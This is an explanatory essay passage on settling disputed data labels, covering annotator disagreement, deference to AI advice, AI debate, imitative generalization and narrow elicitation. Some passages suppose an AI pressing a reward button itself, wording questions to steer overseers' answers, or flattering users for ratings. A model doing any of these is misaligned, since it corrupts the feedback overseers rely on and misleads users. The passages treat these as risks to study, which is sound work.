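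The readers may also have disagreed because they lacked context. They did not see who had written a comment or which discussion it came from, and knowing what the writer had been waiting for might have brought their answers together. All the readers were native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users are mostly elsewhere, so they may also have misread some slang in the same way. Demszky and colleagues cite earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers distinguished largely the same dimensions of emotion. That is reassuring about the categories, but it doesn't show that both groups would read a particular joke the same way.

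The judgments were not arbitrary, however. When the researchers randomly split each comment's readers into two groups and compared their judgments, they found shared patterns along as many separate dimensions as there were emotions. Readers agreed most about gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least about grief and nervousness.

Demszky and colleagues trained a language model on the published labels. Its average F1 score was only 0.46, yet Kucharski calculated that it predicted those labels better than 87% of the readers did. The model had learned what a rule requiring two votes tends to produce, which is a different skill from identifying how the writer felt. Someone would have to ask the writers to find out whether the model or the readers identified their feelings better.

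### Coin flips and chest X-rays

When experts disagree about a case, it is also harder to show skill by matching their labels. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, consider questions on which each expert has a 60% chance of giving the majority's answer. Another equally good expert can expect to score 60%, compared with 50% for a coin flip, and has almost no chance of scoring 80 out of 100. If each expert's chance is 90% instead, the expected score rises to 90%, while a coin flip still scores 50%.

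The study then compared AI models with three radiologists on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. When identifying support devices, the three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on images where all five labels agreed, more than 22 points above Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. Where the labels were split three to two, the three radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while the models scored about 0.76. On enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 was two points behind the three radiologists across all images, but 35 points behind on those with unanimous labels.

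Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for cases with high and low agreement. This would stop a developer from mistaking a weak model for an expert. It helps less with a model that may be better than the experts, because if all five radiologists overlook a feature, their labels will be unanimous but wrong. The model's correct answers would then lower its score on the high-agreement cases, which look the most trustworthy.

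### One truth or several?

Plank calls disagreement between reasonable readings "human label variation". Chew and colleagues' statistical framework separates errors from personal interpretations and includes a test for this variation. They looked at who accepted whose labels.

They used the same 500 sentence pairs, from the VariErr collection, on which they had compared two definitions of error. The four annotators had also explained their answers, and two months later they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The test estimates how the chance of acceptance depends on the sentence pair, the author of the label, the judge, and the particular combination of author and judge:

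log odds of acceptance = average + pair of sentences + author + judge + (author with judge).

If everyone has the same concept and some examples are simply hard, acceptance should vary mainly between sentence pairs. If annotators have their own interpretations, it should vary mainly between people, and some people should consistently accept one another's labels more than chance would suggest. The estimated variances were:

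| Source of variation | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| Sentence pair | 0.94 |
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Author of the label | 0.02 |
| Combination of author and judge | 0.23 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better than one shared truth, though they found some of both. The evidence seems more evenly balanced. Their formal criterion for individual truths is that the variances for authors and for combinations should be much larger than the variance for sentence pairs, but both are smaller. Their conclusion depends largely on differences between judges, and a strict judge may have the same concept as a lenient one but expect a better explanation.

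With only four people, one unusually strict judge could also have a large effect. The 16 combinations include each person judging their own labels, so part of the variance in the last row may come from people accepting their own reasoning. A typical judge had about a 90% chance of accepting a typical label, which suggests that the annotators understood one another fairly well.

If the test finds stable groups of annotators, the groups may have different but equally good interpretations, but there are other possible explanations. Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut, such as judging that one sentence follows from another when the two have many words in common. Experts might also form one group and novices another. Chew and colleagues call the test's results evidence for human label variation rather than proof.

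Annotators' responses to one another's explanations can help tell error from a difference in meaning. Labels and agreement rates alone don't capture these responses. An annotator who overlooked a feature may withdraw a label after reading a colleague's explanation that mentions it. If annotators understand one another's reasons and still keep their own labels, a difference in meaning becomes more likely.

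### Better than annotators at predicting a group

A developer doesn't need to decide which individual is right if the goal is to estimate the share of a group who would call a comment toxic. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked whether people or language models estimate such shares more accurately.

For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 women and at least 50 men said whether they personally found it toxic. The researchers also collected judgments from non-binary people. Other people and several language models then estimated what percentage of each group would find the comment toxic, without seeing any of the answers. The researchers compared these estimates with the share of each group who had answered yes.

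A single GPT estimate was closer to the group's share than a single person's estimate was, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgments, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own yes-or-no answers. This sounds more impressive than it is. Suppose that 30% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, so it is far from 30% whichever she gives. Its average squared error is

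0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

Averaging four women's answers reduces this to 0.21 / 4 = 0.0525. A model would do equally well if its estimate were off by 23 percentage points, for example if it answered 53%. The model can therefore be "better than annotators" while being wrong about what most women think. Each woman in this example reported her own reaction correctly, but one reaction is a poor estimate of a percentage.

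People who estimate a group's opinion can make mistakes, and averaging their estimates removes only some of them. Amin and colleagues give the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates as

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k,

where μ is the error that the estimators have in common on average, V is how much individual estimates vary around it, and γ is the correlation between their remaining errors. Only the last term shrinks as more people take part. With μ = 0.1, V = 0.06 and γ = 0.2, one estimate has an error of 0.07 and ten have an error of about 0.027, but no number of estimates brings it below 0.022. In the experiment, people on average underestimated how many members of a group would find a comment toxic. Women's estimates of men's opinions were particularly inaccurate.

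The models had an advantage mainly for large groups, and when compared with only a handful of human labels. On a second dataset, of chatbot conversations, the one model tested was less accurate for more specific groups and generally worse at predicting the judgments of smaller racial groups. People also did better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues say that people remain essential for groups that appear rarely, or mostly as stereotypes, in the training data.

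In this task, the developer wants a human simulator, because the right answer is what people would say. The model can correct one person's guess about the group, but it can't show that the group is wrong, because the group's answers are the standard. Whether that standard is the right one depends on the concept. If "toxic" is response-dependent and the relevant response is a quick personal reaction, the share of yes answers is close to the truth itself. If the relevant response is what people would say after reading the whole exchange, the group's quick answers are only evidence of the right answer, and all 50 people could have missed the same thing.

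When Amin and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning modes, the estimates often became worse. The written reasoning suggested that the models had drifted from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. This was an error by the experiment's standard, but it might also have been a sensible judgment about a different concept, and some members of the group might have accepted it after hearing the reasons. The researchers collected only people's first reactions, so we can't tell how many would have accepted it.

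## How should a disputed case be decided in practice?

The simplest way to find out whether annotators would accept a model's answer is to show them the evidence behind it and ask again. For example, a doctor who called a mole benign can look at the patch of texture the model's answer was based on, then keep or withdraw the label.

The test works only if people weigh the model's explanation rather than defer to the model. Researchers check for deference by asking questions with known answers and comparing how people respond when the model is right and when it is wrong.

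### Do explanations correct people or just persuade them?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In half of the sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it at random. Sometimes the adviser opposed the person's first answer:

| Adviser's position | Sessions | People who switched to it |
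| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

True arguments were more persuasive than false ones, but about half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up. A change of mind is therefore weak evidence that the model was right. If a developer initially thinks the model and the annotator are equally likely to be right, the annotator's switch raises the odds in the model's favour by a factor of 0.747/0.507, or about 1.5, which gives the model a 60% probability of being right. A mistaken model might argue less persuasively than an adviser assigned to defend a falsehood, but it isn't safe to assume so.

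Bare suggestions can also change labels substantially. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had annotators mark the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Annotators who worked without help chose 40% of GPT-4's themes by this majority rule. Among other annotators, who saw GPT-4's picks as suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, and telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the rise. GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, though its answers had not changed. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

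The annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Perhaps GPT-4 had pointed out themes that the first group overlooked. But the themes weren't checked against an outside source, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 corrected the annotators or they simply deferred to it. A developer would be wrong to treat the new labels as independent confirmation of GPT-4's answers.

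The information people see when judging a case affects how accurate they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested different kinds of help for people checking facts in answers from Google's Gemini. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. When they could see the web searches and quotations it had collected, but not its conclusions, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. Adding its reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people where it was wrong.

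This suggests showing annotators the evidence without the verdict. But when the researchers repeated the test with people who had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and seeing verdicts with confidence scores made them do worse.

Other results are mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging. People reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes and gained more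 from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice.

### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain on little-known scientific topics, where judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate but did not improve after hearing one adviser.

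The second result is less impressive than it looks. The judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic, so answering at random after the debate would also have raised their score. The five human experiments averaged about a hundred judgments each, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than chance.

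Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic setup, in which people knew a model's answer and that it was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In Jain and colleagues' study, seeing an argument for each verdict neither helped nor misled people, who may have ignored both arguments.

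Discussion among judges can also go wrong. When panels of similar judges deliberated in a study by Carro and colleagues, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Stronger models may also be harder to supervise by any of these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues in which debate worked better than the other methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

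A developer who wants to re-ask annotators should record their first answers, show them the evidence before any verdict, and include some disputes whose answers are already known. The developer can use those known cases to measure how often a bad argument persuades annotators, as Huang and colleagues did with planted errors when they tested audit-then-score. For rudeness, the known cases would have to be ones everybody already agrees on, which may be easier to judge than the disputed ones.

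### Judging a rule instead of a case

A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Paul Christiano's proposal of imitative generalization avoids relying on such explanations. Developers search for written instructions that would help people label examples correctly, instead of asking a model for labels. People then use the instructions to label new examples, and a model learns to imitate their labels.

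The standard illustration is a set of dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A model could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules match the labels, but only the first works for a husky on grass. People who have never seen a husky would still find the rule about white pixels absurd, and imitative generalization makes use of that reaction. It looks for the instructions *z* with the highest value of

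log P<sub>H</sub>(z) + Σ log P<sub>H</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, z).

P<sub>H</sub>(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the labelled data. The sum measures how well people who follow the instructions predict each label y<sub>i</sub> from its example x<sub>i</sub>. The two rules about huskies score equally well on the sum, so the choice between them depends on plausibility.

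Systematic errors can still make the method choose the wrong rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 moles, annotators called all 100 pale melanomas benign, and a rule that copied this mistake predicted the labels better than the true rule by 469 bits. To choose the true rule anyway, people would have to consider it 2<sup>469</sup> times more plausible before seeing the labels, and nobody has that much confidence.

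The instructions could instead describe the annotators as well as the moles: "Pale melanomas are malignant, but these annotators overlook them." This predicts the labels just as well as "pale moles are benign", so we can again choose between them by plausibility. Dermatologists know that some melanomas lack pigment and would prefer the first description. When they later label new photographs for disease, they will call pale melanomas malignant. But if no doctor had heard of a pale melanoma, the false rule would probably seem more plausible, and the method would choose it.

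Imitative generalization remains a research proposal with serious open problems. People are often poor judges of how plausible an unfamiliar claim is, which is partly why science needs experiments. Some knowledge is also hard to write down, such as a faint texture that a model recognises instantly but that might take pages to describe. One suggestion is to let the instructions include a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A person could then notice that a "snow detector" was enough to produce the answer "husky". But the notes would have to be accurate, and nobody knows whether people could understand a large network well enough to check them.

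### Rewriting the policy when a model misreads it

Companies that moderate online content already revise written rules in a simpler way. In the procedure OpenAI described in 2023, policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. A language model then uses the rule to label the same examples, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its labels, look for ambiguous wording, rewrite the rule and repeat the comparison.

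In a more recent version, the model reads the policy every time it classifies something. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that do this, called gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer gives them a policy and a message, and they reason about whether the message breaks the policy. The developer can change the policy without new labels or more training.

A forum's rule might define a message as rude if it "shows disregard for the reader". The model labels a blunt regional greeting as rude, and the experts disagree. After reading the model's reasons, they add an exception for wording that is customary between the people concerned. The model's label now matches theirs, but its first label may have been right under the original wording. The experts have either written down what they always meant or changed the rule, and the final text doesn't show which. Keeping the old versions, with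 a note of the case that prompted each change, would help later readers find out.

The procedure depends on the experts knowing what the rule is for. It can also stop too early, because repeatedly rewriting the rule will eventually get the model and the experts to agree on the examples being used. Testing the rule on new examples would show whether it works more widely. Even then, agreement would not make it a good rule, as with the detailed hate speech guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

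Written rules have an advantage over thousands of separate labels because the people they affect can read them and object. Jain and colleagues point out that people will still have to write the rules even if AI systems take over the rating.

### Asking about the cases that matter

If a few candidate concepts fit the existing labels, a model can look for cases whose label depends on which concept is intended, and ask people to label them. This is a form of active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people label. In the ideal case, each question rules out half of the remaining candidates, so six questions reduce 64 candidates to one.

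For "rude", the candidate definitions might be messages with harsh words, messages that offend the recipient, and messages that break a convention the two people share. Most labelled emails won't distinguish between these definitions, but friendly insults between old friends will, as will a polite note that hurts the recipient. DivDis and the video-game experiment by Armstrong and colleagues both used this idea by having a person choose between concepts that fit the training examples equally well.

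The true concept has to be among the candidates, or the questions will lead to the best of the wrong ones. People also have to be able to answer the questions. The most informative cases are often strange ones, where people's judgments are least reliable, and a model that treats a hesitant guess as a firm answer will become confident in the wrong concept. Annotators should therefore be able to answer "it depends" or "I don't know".

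People sometimes have no view on a disputed case until someone asks them. When pathologists renamed the non-invasive thyroid tumour, they set a useful rule for future labels, but it doesn't show what every earlier label meant.

Yudkowsky warns in Arbital's entry on the strawberry that an AI unsure which concept the watcher has in mind might test the candidates by making a plastic strawberry or pressing the button itself. Either experiment would favour the wrong concept and interfere with the answers that were supposed to tell the AI what the watcher meant.

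Yudkowsky suggests the AI should describe the alternatives instead of producing them. It could ask, "Would a plastic copy that you couldn't tell from a real strawberry count?" The watcher would say no, though the copy would fool her. A clinic could ask doctors whether a mole that looks harmless but contains cancer cells is malignant, and any doctor would say yes.

This remedy depends on honest descriptions. A model that can predict how people will react to each wording could choose one that gets the answer it expects or prefers, and the studies of AI advisers suggest this would not be difficult. A human could write the questions instead, or a separate model could point out what a description leaves out. If the first model can mislead both, the answers are no longer independent evidence of what people mean. Yudkowsky also mentions a more cautious policy of staying close to the labelled examples.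 An AI that always saw people buy strawberries at the supermarket would buy the same brand from the same shop. The policy is safe because it gives up most of what a better model might add.

### Leaving the borderline cases alone

Another option is to leave the case undecided. Christiano and colleagues do this with what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that have a clear answer once the facts are known.

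Their own example is a strawberry that an AI has built on a plate, atom by atom. Whether the object is really a strawberry may have no clear answer, so they don't require the AI to give one. But people can ask where it came from, which is a clear question. If they wanted a strawberry picked from a plant, the AI must not claim that this one was. It may say only that something happened that they wouldn't understand. People can then ask the same question about the plant, and about the seed it grew from, until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

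For some disputed labels, a developer can record the facts people agree on and leave the disputed label blank. For example, people may disagree over whether a message is rude but agree about who sent it, what it replied to and whether the recipient complained.

Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation may be enough even for very powerful AI. If things are going well, people are clearly alive, healthy and free to think. If that becomes debatable, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to settle debatable cases.

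Christiano and colleagues also suggest a way to train on unclear cases without forcing an answer. Trainers compare a model's answer with an alternative and penalise the model only if its answer is clearly worse, instead of rewarding it for matching a label. A model could then call Ng's 2 mm scratch a defect or not, without penalty. Another AI would point out how the human judge might be wrong, and the judge would withhold judgment when the doubts seemed serious. This removes many of the mistakes that would otherwise teach a model to imitate people. It doesn't help when everyone is confidently wrong and no critic raises the right doubt. They also admit that a sophisticated enough AI might make people doubt anything, which would leave no labels.

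### Can wiser people decide later?

Christiano and colleagues would leave the remaining questions about what people ultimately want to a chain of trusted successors. Each person in the chain would judge only the next day and choose who decides after that. Meanwhile, the AI would keep everyone safe and preserve their options, and it would later act on the conclusions of the people at the end of the chain.

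Small mistakes could accumulate. If each handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going irreparably wrong, the chance of completing 1,000 safely would be about 37%. At one handover a day, that would take less than three years. Christiano and colleagues reply that people without AI already depend on their future selves in this way. That is fair, but people today also correct one another, and they don't usually give one chain of successors control of a powerful machine.

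Someone could also influence the chain without anyone noticing. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips, though no single day looked wrong. They suggest comparing this person with versions of the same person who might have watched other adverts. If nearly all the others think the paperclips are a bad idea, the AI should distrust the one who wants to make them.

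Comparing possible versions of a person can also fail. If people slowly lost their reason unless the air had a particular composition, most possible versions of a person would go mad, and the sane one would look like the exception. The proposed remedy is to give extra weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived. This is sensible, but someone has to judge which conditions are alike.

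For everyday labels, the main objection to deferring a decision is that someone still has to act in the meantime. A moderator who hasn't decided whether a message is rude must either leave it up or take it down. Deferral works best when the interim choice is easy to reverse, such as hiding a message for an hour while somebody reads the whole exchange.

### Four disputed labels

The procedures are more useful together. For any disputed label, a developer can ask whether an outside check exists, whether annotators would change their minds if they knew more, whether they would then agree, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

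| Label | Outside check | Do informed annotators change their minds? | Do they then agree? | Worse mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant mole | Biopsy and later course | Usually | Mostly, but less on early melanomas | Missing a cancer |
| Rude message | None | Some do | Perhaps only within a community | Depends on how the label is used |
| Valid proof | Proof-checking program | Nearly always | Nearly always | Accepting a false proof |
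| Helpful answer | For factual parts only | On facts | On facts, less on tone | Rewarding pleasant but bad advice |

Suppose a model calls a mole malignant and a dermatologist calls it benign. The dermatologist can decide whether to remove it before the label is settled, by comparing the harm of each possible mistake. If missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as removing a harmless mole, removal is worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma is above 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. A reliable model's warning will often raise the chance above that threshold, and removal also provides tissue for a biopsy.

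Showing the dermatologist the model's reasons may help, but it is a poor substitute for a biopsy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose images of moles with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 79.9% when they were given only a model's diagnosis and 82.7% when they were also given its explanations, although 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanations. They always saw the images without explanations first, so some of the gain may come from looking twice. The model's explanations used features that dermatologists had already named and marked for it, so the study doesn't show how doctors would react to a sign new to medicine.

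If pathologists disagree about the tissue, the questions may not settle which label is right. The patient still has to decide about treatment, and should do so with a doctor who explains the risk and the disagreement. The medical profession should decide whether such moles count as melanomas in future, and can compare how patients fare under each definition.

Suppose a model flags a blunt greeting as rude and the annotators are divided. No laboratory test can settle this. The recipient can say whether it hurt, though they may have misunderstood it, and the sender can say what they meant, though they may be making excuses. The annotators should see the whole exchange and a note on the dialect written by people who speak it, then label the message again without seeing the model's judgment. If nearly all of them withdraw the label "rude", the original label was probably a mistake. If they keep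 to their views and the split follows the communities they come from, a label that records which communities find the message rude is more accurate than a majority vote.

The harm from a wrong label depends on what the label does. If it only prompts the sender to reread the message, a mistake in either direction does little harm. If it suspends their account, wrongly flagging a dialect could shut its speakers out of a forum, while failing to flag real abuse could drive other people away. When informed readers remain divided, neither the model's judgments nor the annotators' labels can establish which standard is correct. The forum's members should choose it, directly or through moderators who answer to them, and people on both sides of a decision should be able to appeal. A majority could still choose a standard unfair to a minority, so the minority needs a say in the rule as well as a right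 of appeal.

When an annotator marks a proof invalid because one step seems not to follow, but a model says the proof is valid, a formal check is a better way to decide than a vote. Someone can translate the proof into a formal language, and a program such as Lean can check every step. If the check succeeds, the formal theorem is proved. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original, since a mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Failing to translate the proof doesn't show that it is invalid, because the translation may just be difficult.

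Mathematicians who disagree about a proof normally come to agree when somebody supplies the missing step or a counterexample. Accepting a false proof can do serious harm because others may build on it, while a short delay usually does little. These considerations don't settle a dispute when "correct" on a marking sheet also means complete enough for a student or clear enough for a journal. The teacher or editor has to set that standard, and it would be better to give it a separate label so that a model isn't marked wrong about logic for leaving out an explanation.

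Someone tells a chatbot that they plan to quit their job and sell candles. One answer praises their courage, and the other points out that by their own figures they would lose money on every candle. The annotators rate the praise as more helpful, while a scoring model rates the warning higher.

Annotators can check the arithmetic independently, and those who do will probably change their minds about the praise. The business's later success or failure is weaker evidence, because a business can fail after good advice or succeed by luck after bad advice. Even when people agree on the facts, they will still differ over how blunt the warning should be and how far a chatbot should question a choice someone has already made.

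Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally" more accurate than AI about human preferences. But a person can prefer praise today and wish next year that they had been warned. A developer could ask users again after a few weeks, or ask them in advance whether they want encouragement or criticism. Immediate ratings are also misleading because users notice and mark down needlessly harsh answers but may reward flattery for as long as it works. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o showed this risk.

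When informed people still disagree about which answer is better, the user should decide the tone and their own aims. The developer has to decide what the chatbot won't do even if a user wants it, such as inventing sales figures, and should publish those limits so outsiders can challenge them. If the advice could harm someone else, such as a relative whose savings would pay for the candles, the user's preference isn't enough to settle what counts as helpful.
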